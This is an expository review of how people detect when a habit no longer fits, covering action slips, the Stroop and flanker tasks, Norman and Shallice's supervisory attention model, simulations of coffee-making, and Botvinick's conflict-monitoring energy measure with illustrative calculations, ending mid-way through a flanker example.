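# How people detect that a habit no longer fits: supervisory attention, conflict monitoring and action slips

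## Habits, overrides and the tasks used to study them

People do much of what they do each day out of habit, and sometimes the habit doesn't suit the occasion. Psychologists have long asked how people notice this, or fail to, and now study the question under names such as action slips, cognitive control and conflict monitoring. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the American psychologist Donald Norman gives the example of leaving his university by car and meaning to stop at a fish store. The route to the store is almost the same as his route home, except for one turn-off. If the plan to turn isn't active enough in his mind when he reaches the turn-off, he drives home as usual instead of going to the store.

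To get his fish, Norman has to notice before the turn that the usual route is wrong today, stop himself from following it, and take the turn to the store instead. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. Norman points out that people sometimes catch a slip just before they make it and still can't prevent the first part of the movement, so noticing doesn't guarantee stopping. He also concludes that if a person can begin a wrong act and then catch it, some mechanism must be monitoring behaviour, separate from whatever selects and carries out the act.

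How people notice their own slips has received less attention than one might expect. Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, drew on a diary collection of nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes, and remarked that psychologists had learned a good deal from slips but had largely ignored how people detect them.

An abandoned plan is not always an error. Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, describes someone who means to take the garbage out after dinner but ends up on the couch with a book. That person may have changed their mind, in which case there is no error to notice. Norman still wants the fish when he reaches the turn-off, so he does have an error to notice.

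### Habit, prepotent response, cognitive control

A habit is a well-practised response that a familiar situation sets off without deliberation. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) explains that when a person repeats a rewarded action in a stable setting, memory gradually links the two, until the setting alone is enough to bring the action to mind. Its opening example is a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows that it has recently closed for renovations. People can override a habit if they have enough motivation and opportunity, and a habit need not conflict with what they want. For example, buckling a seat belt out of habit makes a person safer even if they weren't thinking about safety.

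Some psychologists reject this picture. Kruglanski and Szumowska argued in 2020 that goals drive all human action, including habits. On their view, the professor went to the closed door because a leftover goal of using the old entrance outweighed his newer goal of using another one. Wood and colleagues reply that no experiment could refute this claim, because its defenders can always propose another goal that the experimenters failed to rule out. They also cite direct tests. In one, after extensive training to choose carrots, hungry people kept choosing them even when they could have had M&Ms, whatever their implicit attitudes to either food. The dispute matters less for the problem of noticing, because on both accounts the professor was heading for the wrong door and something had to make him realise it.

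Estimates of how much daily behaviour is habitual vary. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, used ecological momentary assessment, which asks people about their behaviour repeatedly during ordinary days. In the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), Vincent said that habit triggers two-thirds of daily actions. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) cites lower estimates, of a third to a half. Part of the gap may come from whether researchers counted actions started out of habit or actions carried through out of habit. In the 2025 study, for instance, exercise often began habitually but was less likely than other behaviour to be carried through automatically.

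Vincent added that most of these habits agreed with what people intended. This makes it harder to explain how people notice when a habit is wrong. A person who stopped to check every habit would nearly always find nothing wrong, and would lose the speed and ease that make habits useful. The checking process therefore has to be selective without prior information about which habits are wrong.

A prepotent response is the response that a stimulus activates most strongly, whether or not it is right for the task. It often comes from habit, but a few minutes of pressing the same button can also make pressing prepotent. Cognitive control means the processes that bias perception and action towards the current goal and against stronger habits. Questienne, van Dijck and Gevers (2021), in *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, describe a driver waiting at a red light in front of a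 policeman who has one hand up. When the light turns green, the muscles of the driver's right leg tighten even though the policeman's hand is still up. Driving off is the prepotent response, and cognitive control keeps the car still and the driver's attention on the policeman.

### Three laboratory tasks

To study overrides in the laboratory, experimenters need a response strong enough to need overriding. *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024), a meta-analysis, notes that researchers have found it difficult to induce habits in human laboratory tasks. Most research on control has therefore used either a habit people already have or a bias that the task creates within minutes.

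In the **Stroop task**, participants name the ink color of a printed word. When "green" appears in red ink, they have to suppress the habit of reading the word and give the weaker response, naming the ink. Psychologists call this an incongruent trial because the distracting feature, here the word, points to a wrong response. On a congruent trial, such as "blue" in blue ink, it points to the right one.

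The task comes from Stroop's *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935). He had 100 students name the colours of solid squares and the ink colours of words that spelled other colours. They took an average of 63.3 seconds for a hundred squares and 110.3 seconds for a hundred words, which is 74 percent longer. In a separate experiment, 70 students read colour words aloud while ignoring the ink. Conflicting ink added only 2.3 seconds per hundred words, a difference too small for Stroop to call reliable. This asymmetry is good evidence that habit is involved, because the word and its ink colour conflict equally in both experiments, but only reading, the practised response, interferes with the other.

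Stroop told his students to correct every mistake, but on the conflicting sheets 59 percent of them left some uncorrected, 2.6 on average in 200 responses. He recognized that a student might have missed an error or might have noticed it and left it uncorrected. He had no accurate way to measure which had happened, so he added a time penalty to the scores.

In the **flanker task**, participants respond to the middle letter in a row and ignore its neighbours. In a version that Questienne and colleagues describe, participants press left for S or M and right for P or H. When the row is SSPSS, the correct response is to press right, but the four S's activate the left response. The participant has to narrow attention to the middle letter and withhold the left press.

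This task involves little habit in the everyday sense, since nobody arrives with years of practice at pressing left for S. But people automatically take in the neighbouring letters along with the target, and the instructions have just given those letters a response. The letters in the row SSMSS also differ, but they all require a left press. Participants reported a stronger urge to make an error on SSPSS than on SSMSS, which suggests that they could feel the competition between two responses over and above the mismatch between letters. Questienne and colleagues caution that participants could see the letters clearly and may have based their ratings on that.

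**The go/no-go task** presents letters one at a time. In the version that Casey and colleagues used in 1997, participants pressed a button for every letter except X. Most of the letters weren't X, so pressing became prepotent. When an X appeared, on a no-go trial, participants had to do nothing. This is the purest test of stopping among the three tasks, because the Stroop and flanker tasks also require participants to produce another response in place of the one they stop.

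Studies that use these tasks often discuss two brain areas. The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, next to the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lies on their upper outer side. According to one influential theory, the ACC detects response conflict, the simultaneous activation of responses that a person can't make together, and signals to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which then strengthens control. Researchers still disagree about whether the ACC detects conflict or something else.

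### The controller that "just knows"

That theory addressed a gap that Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) described in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*. Psychologists had made progress on what control does once it is operating, such as how it strengthens the colour-naming response in the Stroop task, but had much less to say about what brings it into operation. In existing theories, control arrived when the situation required it, with no explanation of how the system detected the need. Without such an explanation, Botvinick and colleagues wrote, control remains a sort of homunculus that "just knows" when to step in. The homunculus, a little man inside the head, already has the ability that the theory is meant to explain.

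In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed a supervisory attentional system that biases the choice among routine actions. They listed the occasions that call for deliberate attention, including tasks that require a person to overcome a strong habit and tasks "judged to be dangerous or technically difficult". The list seems right as a description of when people need to pay attention, but it doesn't explain who or what does the judging, which must happen before the supervision starts.

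Botvinick and colleagues therefore divided control into a regulative part, which exerts the influence, and an evaluative part, which assesses how much influence the situation demands. Cohen (2017), in *Cognitive Control*, traces the psychological idea partly to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of communication and control systems. A heating system, for example, needs a furnace to produce heat and a thermometer to measure the temperature. Psychologists had been describing only the regulative part.

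The 2001 paper turned the missing evaluative part into three questions.

People can't always know in advance how much control a task will take, and sometimes they seem to find out by trying it. In the Stroop task, participants show more interference on the first one or two trials of a block than on later ones, apparently because something about the early trials leads them to exert more control.

*How is control adjusted?* After an error in a speeded task, people tend to respond more slowly and more accurately. They also adjust without making errors, as when incongruent Stroop trials cause less interference if they are common than if they are rare. In both cases control seems to tighten during the task, and a theory has to explain what causes this.

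Practice makes many difficult tasks close to automatic, so they need less control. Control then has to be withdrawn slowly enough to avoid mistakes. In another of Stroop's experiments, undergraduates practised naming the ink colours of conflicting words day after day, and their mean time fell by 16.8 seconds, about a third. The times alone can't show how much of that improvement came from withdrawing control and how much from using it better.

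Norman's missed turn involved both a failure to recruit control when he needed it and the withdrawal of control through practice. He could talk to a passenger and listen to the radio on the way home only because years of driving that road had made close supervision unnecessary. That practice also left him paying little attention to the road at the one junction where he needed to.

### When nobody announces the change

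Participants in a Stroop experiment, unlike Norman in his car, don't have to discover that their habit no longer fits. The experimenter tells them at the start to name the ink color instead of reading the word, and that rule holds for the whole session. When congruent and incongruent trials are mixed, participants still have some detecting to do, because they can't tell in advance whether the next word will conflict with its ink color.

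Outside the laboratory, people usually get no such instruction when they need it, and the information available to them varies widely. The driver at the green light can see a policeman. The professor had the relevant fact in memory but did not use it until he walked up to a barrier. Norman has only his own intention to rely on, because the road home is open and his habit still gets him home. If the thought of the fish has faded by the time he reaches the turn, only one route is active in his mind, and a mechanism that detects competition between responses would have none to detect. Psychologists call the result a capture error, a slip in which a more frequent routine replaces a similar intended one.

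The case is harder still when a person doesn't know about the change and has to infer it from results. Wood and colleagues describe a 2009 task by Hassin and colleagues in which the correct choices changed several times without warning. Before the task, the experimenters had primed some participants with the goal of achievement, activating it without stating it openly. Those participants learned the newly correct choices, while the others tended to persist with whatever had worked before. Wood and colleagues take the result as evidence that goals and habits guide behaviour in different ways. A single priming experiment can't settle much, but if the finding is sound, it also complicates the search for a signal that a habit no longer fits, because both groups had evidence that a choice had stopped working and only the primed group made good use of it.

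## Norman and Shallice's model of routine and supervised action

In 1980, Norman and Shallice proposed a mechanism by which evidence that a habit has stopped working can change what a person does next. Most experiments on attention at the time dealt with perception, but Norman and Shallice wanted to know how attention contributes to action.

Norman and Shallice began with the observation that action usually needs little attention. People walk along a flat path without thinking about it. They brush an insect off an arm without deciding to, and may not notice doing so. A skilled player can watch the opponent and be only passively aware of hitting the ball. A theory of attention to action therefore has to explain how routine behaviour stays orderly without attention, and what attention adds. Norman and Shallice explained the orderliness by contention scheduling, an automatic competition among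 learned actions. They attributed attention's contribution to the supervisory attentional system, a limited mechanism that can bias that competition.

### Schemas and what activates them

The competitors are schemas, stored units that each run one learned action or skill once selected. Schemas nest inside one another. When someone sets off in a car, the driving schema activates schemas for steering, accelerating, slowing, overtaking and turning, which in turn activate schemas for braking, changing gear and signalling. Norman and Shallice call the activating schema the source schema and the ones below it its component schemas.

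At any moment, a schema is dormant, activated or selected. A dormant schema is stored in memory and has no effect. An activated schema is ready for use and has an activation value that rises and falls. When that value exceeds the schema's threshold, the schema is selected and takes control of a movement or mental operation.

The source schema supplies the initial activation, but it doesn't determine when the action should occur. A driver has the braking schema ready for the whole journey but should brake only at certain moments. Each schema therefore has trigger conditions, which specify when it is suitable, and the better the current situation matches them, the more activation the schema gains. Other active schemas can raise its activation or, more often, lower it. The remaining influences are motivation, which acts slowly by favouring source schemas that serve the person's long-term goals,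 and deliberate attention.

Practice reduces the attention a skill needs. A beginner's schemas each cover a small piece of the skill, and their trigger conditions match real situations poorly, so attention has to activate some schemas and inhibit others. With practice, the pieces join into larger units whose triggers fit the usual circumstances, which is why, according to the model, a habit can run unsupervised. The model also implies that a familiar scene will activate the habit just as strongly on a day when the habit is wrong.

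### How one schema wins

A typist writing "very" can start moving the left middle finger towards the "e" and the right index finger towards the "y" while the left index finger is still on its way to the "v". The "r" has to wait because it needs the same finger as the "v". Contention scheduling resolves such conflicts through lateral inhibition, in which active schemas that need the same muscles or mental processes reduce one another's activation. This widens any lead one schema has, so two incompatible schemas rarely reach threshold together.

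Selection then depends on the threshold alone, and no process checks which candidate is most suitable. Norman and Shallice add that thresholds may differ between schemas and may drop as a schema is used more, which would give a frequent routine a further advantage over a rare one.

Activation matters much less after a schema is selected. Even if its activation falls, a selected schema keeps running until it reaches its goal, completes its operations, is switched off, or lacks a resource or information it needs. A more active schema may be using that resource. A habit is therefore harder to override after it has been selected than before. Before selection, a small change in activation may be enough to keep the habit from starting, but afterwards the same change may have no effect.

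Stopping a movement also takes work. To stop a moving arm, a person has to select another schema that uses muscles to counter the arm's momentum. Norman and Shallice cite experiments in which people had to respond to a separate probe signal while making a movement. They responded more slowly when the probe came at the start or end of the movement than when it came in the middle. When an external stop ended the movement, the delay at the end disappeared. This fits the idea that people need attention to start and stop a movement but mostly not to continue it.

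### What attention changes

The supervisory attentional system monitors activity and raises or lowers the activation of schemas, but it does not select them. When attention to a schema ceases, the schema's activation returns to its normal value. Norman and Shallice kept the system's role this narrow partly because the psychologist Alan Allport had criticised theories of attention for relying on a general-purpose central processor with limited capacity. Their model still contains a general-purpose mechanism of limited capacity, but it can only influence the competition between schemas, which also runs without it.

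The numbers in this example are invented. Norman and Shallice give no such values and leave the strength of lateral inhibition open. Suppose a driver's habit of going straight home receives an input of 0.9 and the intended turn to the fish store receives 0.6. Each schema loses half of the other's input, and both have a threshold of 0.5. The habit's net activation is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.60, and the turn's is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15. Only the habit exceeds the threshold, so the driver goes home.

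If the driver pays attention to the turn, the input for turning rises by 0.5 to 1.1, and the input for the habit falls by 0.3 to 0.6. The net activation is then 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.80 for turning and 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05 for the habit, so the driver turns. The table also shows this invented case with two weaker levels of attention.

| Effect of attention | Habit, net | Intended turn, net | Schema selected |
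|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.15 | Habit |
| Adds 0.1 to the turn | 0.55 | 0.25 | Habit |
| Adds 0.3 to the turn | 0.45 | 0.45 | Neither |
| Adds 0.5 to the turn, takes 0.3 from the habit | 0.05 | 0.80 | Intended turn |

With the boost of 0.1, the driver is attending to the right action and still does the wrong one. Norman and Shallice predict this whenever a stimulus triggers a schema more strongly than attention can support its rival, and they offer the Stroop task as an example, since words intrude on people who are trying to attend to something else. With a boost of 0.3 neither schema reaches threshold, so for the moment the driver does neither. (Real driving would not leave much time for this.)

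If attention lapses before the turn is selected, the values return to 0.60 and 0.15 and the driver goes home. If it lapses just afterwards, the turning schema is already running and can finish. Suppressing a habit is more vulnerable to lapses, because the suppression has to last for as long as the situation keeps triggering the habit. For example, one of the two researchers had decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, but his attention lapsed briefly and he ate the cake.

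### Five situations that need supervision

Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that seem to require deliberate attention. The first is planning and decision-making, when no existing schema will achieve the goal. The second is correcting an action in progress that has gone wrong, which they call trouble shooting. The third is performing new or poorly learned sequences, whose schemas and triggers haven't yet developed. The fourth is performing tasks that seem dangerous or technically difficult, where a mistake would have serious consequences. The fifth is overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation, when the usual action would otherwise be selected. In all five, contention scheduling alone is likely to produce an error.

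Supervision usually improves judgment, but it is too slow to control fast, skilled movement well. It also forces actions that could have run in parallel to happen one after another, because each schema has to wait for its share of attention. Finally, it reduces the influence of trigger conditions, so a person who supervises a practised skill, such as a driver who supervises every gear change in case one is wrong, adjusts less finely to the surroundings and performs less smoothly.

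### What summons the supervisor

Supervision takes effort, so something has to trigger it at the right moments. Norman and Shallice listed five situations that require supervision but didn't explain what triggers it, a gap that Botvinick and colleagues criticized in 2001.

The gap is wider for some of the five than for others. In a new situation, no schema may reach threshold, and a mechanism could in principle detect that. Norman and Shallice come close to this idea when they write that people plan once it is "clear that no existing schemas are sufficient", but they don't explain how it becomes clear. The need to overcome a habit is harder to detect, because a habit that is wrong today can exceed its threshold exactly as it does on days when it is right, and the selection rule doesn't distinguish the two cases.

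Norman and Shallice define will as the direction of action through the supervisory attentional system, and their account of it has a similar gap. Roy D'Andrade pointed out to them that a willed act requires a "mandated decision", meaning conscious knowledge that a particular end is to be attained. They accept this and make the mandate a precondition for the supervisory system's output. The theory still needs to explain what leads a person to form the mandate at the right time.

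The text contains a partial answer. Troubleshooting begins when an unexpected error occurs during an action, and one remedy is to replace the specialised schema that failed with a more general one. The error gives the model a trigger. This trigger would work for the professor who walked to the closed door, since a barrier stopped his routine, but not for Norman on his way to the fish store. Every part of his drive home went as usual, and no schema failed.

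Monitoring is the remaining candidate for what triggers supervision. Norman and Shallice write that the supervisory system can monitor the operation of schemas, and a monitor that compared the drive with the plan to buy fish could catch the mistake before the turn. But they also attribute capture errors to a lack of monitoring, saying that errors occur easily when contention scheduling proceeds without the supervisory system because nothing monitors the action. These two claims are hard to combine into an account of the trigger. If monitoring is always on, the model needs another reason why people miss capture errors, and if it comes on only with supervision, it can't trigger supervision.

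Shallice and Paul Burgess later divided the supervisor into separate processes. Citing their 1996 work, Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, assign the more sophisticated kinds of goal monitoring and error recovery to the supervisory system. Dividing the supervisor helps because monitoring could then continue while the more demanding parts of supervision were idle. A separate monitor would still need something to measure, and Botvinick and colleagues (2001) proposed the conflict between responses, expressed as a number they called energy.

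### A program that makes coffee

For two decades Norman and Shallice's theory existed only in words. Cooper and Shallice saw this as a weakness, because nobody could properly test whether the mechanism would produce orderly behaviour and the errors it was supposed to explain. They wrote a computer simulation of contention scheduling and used it to simulate making instant coffee. They left the supervisory system out of the program, but kept the rule that this system could affect behaviour only by exciting or inhibiting schemas.

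They chose coffee because Myrna Schwartz and colleagues had studied HH, a patient with frontal-lobe damage, as he made it from a hospital breakfast tray. The simulated tray held 13 objects, and the program had 22 schemas, some of them distractors such as eating from a spoon. Activation ranged from 0 to 1, and the selection threshold was 0.6. On every cycle, the program updated each schema's activation based on five influences: its source schema, the surroundings, its competitors, its own current activation and a little random noise.

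The program also gave objects activation values. An active schema for adding sugar excited the representation of the spoon, which in turn excited schemas that could use a spoon. The program needed this to select an object to pick up. The original theory had left out object selection, even though people often slip by using the wrong object.

Cooper and Shallice also gave every schema an explicit goal. Adding sugar from a bowl and adding it from a packet achieve the same goal, so they compete. Cooper and Shallice changed the rule for ending an action as well. In the 1980 version, a fall in activation did not by itself stop a running schema. In the program, a selected schema stops when its activation falls below a competitor's or when its source schema changes state. Weakening a habit can therefore end it partway through if a competitor is active enough.

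A typical run took 397 cycles and 12 actions. The program picked up the coffee packet, tore it, poured the coffee into the mug and put the packet down. It then added sugar with the spoon, and finally milk. The surroundings determined much of the order. For instance, after the program had selected sugar from the bowl, the only part of that job it could physically do was pick something up. Noise added some variety, and on other runs the milk went in before the sugar.

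Cooper and Shallice then changed the program's settings to produce slips. When schemas excited themselves too strongly, the program drank from the sugar bowl before making the coffee. A similar imbalance made it pour from the same sugar packet twice. When source schemas and surroundings both had too little influence, it opened the milk carton and put it down without pouring. With more noise and weaker links from schemas to objects, it emptied the cereal bowl into the mug.

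Cooper and Shallice simulated brain damage by varying one setting, the balance between the influence of source schemas and that of the surroundings. They ran 50 trials at each of 101 values from 0 to 1. The program's behaviour was free of errors only between about 0.75 and 0.95. Between 0.60 and 0.75, with source schemas weaker than normal, it omitted some steps and repeated others, and Cooper and Shallice found several similarities to HH and another patient. Below 0.35 it mostly picked objects up and put them down again. But the program almost never used the wrong object in these trials, while HH often did and put oatmeal in his mug nine times. Cooper and Shallice suggested that HH might have had a second deficit, or that the rest of his breakfast had interfered with his coffee.

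Schwartz and colleagues objected in 1991 that it was unprincipled for the theory to assign non-routine behaviour to the supervisory system and then blame slips in routine behaviour on a loss of supervision. The simulation addresses this objection by showing that slips can arise from poor settings within contention scheduling. Cooper and Shallice assume that stress, fatigue or a failure to monitor the world could cause such settings.

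The program doesn't explain how a person notices the slip. It marks a subgoal as achieved when the schema serving it is deselected, without checking what is in the cup, so if it fails to pour the milk, it can't detect that the coffee is still black. Cooper and Shallice call this goal monitoring "deliberately naïve" and leave anything better to the supervisory system, which they didn't build.

### The same task without schemas

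Four years later Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, asked whether routine action needs schemas at all. (Botvinick had also led the 2001 paper on conflict monitoring.) They acknowledged that Cooper and Shallice's program accounted for an impressive range of data, but raised four objections to models of its type.

They pointed out that the programmers had built the schemas in by hand. To learn a schema, a person would have to know where one sequence of actions ends and the next begins, and there is evidence that people partly rely on already knowing the sequences to find those boundaries. They also objected that the program holds back each step until earlier steps are complete, but has no mechanism that explains how. In their view, this assumes part of what the model should explain.

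Another objection was that schemas handle context poorly. A waiter might have three regular customers, who want no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A single schema for adding sugar can't produce the different amounts, and separate schemas ignore how much the versions have in common. The critics also objected that Cooper and Shallice had needed different disturbances to produce different slips, and that their program never repeated a whole subtask after doing something else, as some patients do. The program also failed to reproduce the finding that omissions make up a larger share of errors in patients who make more errors overall.

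Botvinick and Plaut's alternative was a recurrent neural network, a set of simple connected units in which the activity at one step feeds into the next. Its input described the object being looked at and the object being held, and its output was the next action. The pattern of activity across 50 units between input and output reflected both the current input and what had happened earlier, and no unit stood for making coffee or adding sugar.

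They trained the network on four versions of coffee-making and two of tea-making, together with 267 single-step examples of actions that made sense in a given situation. One coffee sequence had 37 steps, including shifts of gaze such as looking at the spoon. The training procedure compared the network's output with the correct action at each step, then slightly adjusted the connections at the end of each sequence to reduce the differences. Training took 20,000 passes through the examples.

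The trained network then completed 300 test runs without an error. Without instructions about which drink to make, it made coffee in 55 of 100 runs and tea in the other 45. Adding sugar to coffee and adding sugar to tea required identical actions, but the internal patterns for the two differed slightly, which kept the network from finishing the wrong drink. The same property solved the waiter's problem. After training on his three orders, one network produced all three, using very similar internal patterns for their shared steps.

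It also made the network prone to confusing one task with another. Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the activity that passed from one step to the next, using mild noise to represent distraction and heavy noise to represent brain damage. The resulting errors resembled both everyday slips and those of patients. One kind of disturbance thus produced errors for which Cooper and Shallice had used several kinds. This is an advantage, although resemblance is a loose standard for either model. The network also yielded a more demanding prediction about how the timing of an interruption within a subtask affects slips. Botvinick and Bylsma confirmed it in 2005 with people who made coffee repeatedly under frequent interruption.

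The network received an error signal only during training, when its action was compared with the correct one at every step. In the tests, the program updated the simulated tray after every action, "even if incorrect", and the network chose its next action from the result. It could drift from making coffee to making tea with no mechanism to detect the change.

Cooper and Shallice replied in 2006 with *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, which contrasts the two models and reports further simulations that, in their view, revealed theoretical and empirical problems with the network. The main disagreement was over whether schemas and goals cause routine behaviour or merely describe it, which is how Cooper and Shallice read Botvinick and Plaut's position. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) responded in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that the critique was careful and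 constructive but mistook superficial details of implementation for fundamental theoretical issues.

The disagreement over goals matters for noticing errors because detecting a slip, an action the person did not intend, seems to require some record of the intention to compare with the action. Cooper and Shallice's program has explicit goals, and someone could add a better check to it. The network instead has a blend of past actions and current input, so noise that pushes this blend from coffee towards tea also changes the record of what the network was supposed to be doing. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* lists two main shortcomings of the network, an implausible way of learning and an inability to account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour, and proposes learning from reward as a remedy for both.

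*A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures quite readily to new circumstances. Their choice of action depended on more than how often steps had occurred together in the past. These results favour schemas and goals over learned sequences alone. They aren't decisive against Botvinick and Plaut's network, because it was offered as a model of routine behaviour, and people who adapt a routine may be supervising it.

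## Botvinick's model: conflict between responses as the signal

Neither coffee-making model could detect its own errors. Three years before Botvinick and Plaut published their network, Botvinick and colleagues had proposed a signal that doesn't require comparing an action with the intended one. Their conflict-monitoring hypothesis holds that the brain measures the conflict between incompatible responses that are active at the same time, and strengthens control when that conflict is high.

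A monitor of this kind doesn't need information about which response is right. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, applies the idea to speech errors and compares such a monitor to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire from the level of smoke alone.

### Why conflict could mean that control is too weak

Processes running at the same time in the brain can interfere with each other when they share a pathway, which Botvinick and colleagues call crosstalk. One of their examples is a 1975 experiment by Shaffer, in which people tried to type from dictation while reading aloud and did far worse at both. The explanation is that what people heard and what they saw each activated both speech and typing. In tasks like this, people sometimes say what they should have typed, or type what they should have said.

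Alan Allport, whose criticism had influenced Norman and Shallice, argued that crosstalk explains much of what psychologists had attributed to a central processor with limited capacity. On this view, one of the main functions of control is to keep processes from interfering with one another. Botvinick and colleagues further concluded that if control exists partly to prevent conflict, then conflict is a sign that control is currently too weak.

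It is less safe to infer from a lack of conflict that control is strong enough, because there may be nothing competing with the habit.

The idea had predecessors. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne suggested by 1960 that conflict leads people to shift their attention, which then reduces the conflict. Soar, a problem-solving program from 1987, starts solving a problem when it reaches an impasse, such as a clash between incompatible rules. Botvinick and colleagues also thought the idea seemed implicit in Norman and Shallice's theory. Since contention scheduling serves mainly to prevent conflict among schemas, supervision would presumably begin when it can't resolve a conflict efficiently. Norman and Shallice never specified this trigger, but it would fill the gap in their account.

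### A number for conflict

Berlyne set three requirements for a measure of conflict. It should rise with the number of competing responses and with their activation, and it should be greatest when they are equally active.

Many formulas meet these requirements. Berlyne's own formula multiplied the average activation of the competitors by their entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of options. The units in a neural network have activations, so a modeller has to choose a rule for converting these into probabilities. Dividing each activation by the total turns activations of 0.9 and 0.1 into probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whereas an exponential rule common in neural networks gives about 0.69 and 0.31.

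Botvinick and colleagues avoided this choice by using energy, a quantity that Hopfield defined for neural networks in 1982:

E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, and the sums run over all the units of interest. Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so the weight between them is negative, and the minus sign at the front makes the energy positive.

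Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) explain in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* that, with two response units, energy reduces to the product of the units' activations, scaled by the strength of the inhibition. Only positive activation counts, so energy can't fall below zero. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) point out in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* that the double sum counts each pair of units twice. The table below uses invented activations, counts each pair once and sets the weight to −1, so energy equals the product of the two activations.

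| Activation of one response | Activation of the other | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

These values satisfy Berlyne's requirements. Doubling both activations from 0.3 to 0.6 quadruples the energy. Adding a third response at 0.6 makes three competing pairs and raises the energy from 0.36 to 1.08. If two responses' activations must add up to 1, energy is greatest when each is 0.5.

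The two middle rows show a weakness of energy, which can't distinguish a weak tie from a strong response with a faint rival. Nozari describes conflict as a state in which several candidates have similar activation, so that no response stands out. By that description, 0.3 and 0.3 is a conflict and 0.9 and 0.1 is barely one, yet both have an energy of 0.09. Berlyne's measure gives 0.30 for the tie and 0.23 for the clear winner, if the conversion rule is division by the total. Energy has the advantage of not requiring an assumption about the conversion rule.

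Later modellers have nevertheless kept the measure. *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (2011) omits the weight and multiplies the activations of a left and a right response. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* also computes energy from two response units.

### One incongruent Stroop trial

Botvinick and colleagues first calculated energy in a model of the Stroop task that Cohen and Huston published in 1994. The model has units for ink colours, for words, for the two tasks (naming the colour and reading the word) and for the possible spoken responses. Units in the same layer inhibit one another. Botvinick and colleagues added one more unit, whose activity equals the energy in the response layer. In this first study, the added unit had no effect on the rest of the model.

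In a later version of the simulation, Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, the connection from a word to its response has a weight of 2.5, and the connection from an ink colour to its response has a weight of 1.5. The difference represents people's greater practice at reading words than at naming colours. This version's plot differs slightly from the published figure but matches one made with old code from the original simulations.

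Suppose the word "green" appears in red ink. Before presenting the stimulus, the program switches on the colour-naming unit and lets the model settle, while inhibiting the response units so that neither responds too early. It then presents the stimulus and stops inhibiting them. Both response units rise towards a resting level above zero, so energy climbs quickly at the start of every trial, even a congruent one.

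When the word GREEN appears in red ink, the word activates the response "green" through its strong connection, and the ink activates "red" through its weaker one. The two responses inhibit each other. The colour-naming unit excites the ink units, which gives "red" enough activation to win. Until it wins, both responses are active and energy stays high. On a congruent trial, the word and the ink activate the same response, and its competitor receives little activation. Botvinick and colleagues averaged 100 trials of each type and found the highest energy on incongruent trials.

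Control reduces conflict between the responses, as an example with invented activations shows. Suppose that strong control raises the ink unit to 0.9 and holds the word unit at 0.3. "Red" then receives 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and "green" receives 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. With weaker control, the ink unit might reach only 0.7 and the word unit might rise to 0.4. The inputs are then 1.05 and 1.00, so the responses compete almost equally. In the full simulation, peak energy likewise rose on incongruent trials when the researchers weakened the input from the colour-naming unit.

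Energy can also be high when there is no habit to override. In another simulation, Botvinick and colleagues gave a model of word reading either a whole word or only its first two letters. The letters FI activate FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE, which are all acceptable completions and compete until one wins. Energy rose much higher and lasted longer for the two letters than for the whole word. High energy therefore indicates that a choice is unsettled, but it doesn't show that the leading response is wrong. As Nozari notes, a system that uses conflict to detect errors also needs a way to decide how much conflict counts as an error.

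### From conflict back to control

In their second study, Botvinick and colleagues used the monitor's output to adjust control. Their flanker model has letter units for each position in the row, two response units, and three attention units that strengthen the left, centre and right positions. Each trial starts with three processing cycles in which the program directs attention to the centre. The letters then appear, and the model runs with random noise until one response unit reaches its threshold.

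At the end of the trial, the program adds up the energy from every cycle. (Botvinick and colleagues could have used the peak instead, and they describe their choice as arbitrary.) It then calculates the level of control, C, for the next trial:

C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

Here t is the trial number, E(t) is that trial's energy, and α and β convert energy into the scale used for control. The parameter λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old level of control carries over, so Blais and colleagues compare it to a memory. A larger λ makes control depend more on earlier trials and less on the latest one.

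For the flanker task, Botvinick and colleagues used λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08. Suppose C is 1.2 and an incongruent trial produces an energy of 0.20 (an invented value). The new value of C is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.20 + 1.08), or 1.58. If the trial had been congruent, with an energy of 0.02, the new value would have been 1.18.

The centre attention unit receives an input of C, and each side unit receives (3 − C)/2. These inputs always total 3, so increasing attention to the centre reduces attention to the flankers. The next table shows one incongruent trial and three congruent ones, again with invented energies of 0.20 and 0.02.

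| Point in the sequence | Centre | Each side |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| After an incongruent trial | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| After one congruent trial | 1.37 | 0.81 |
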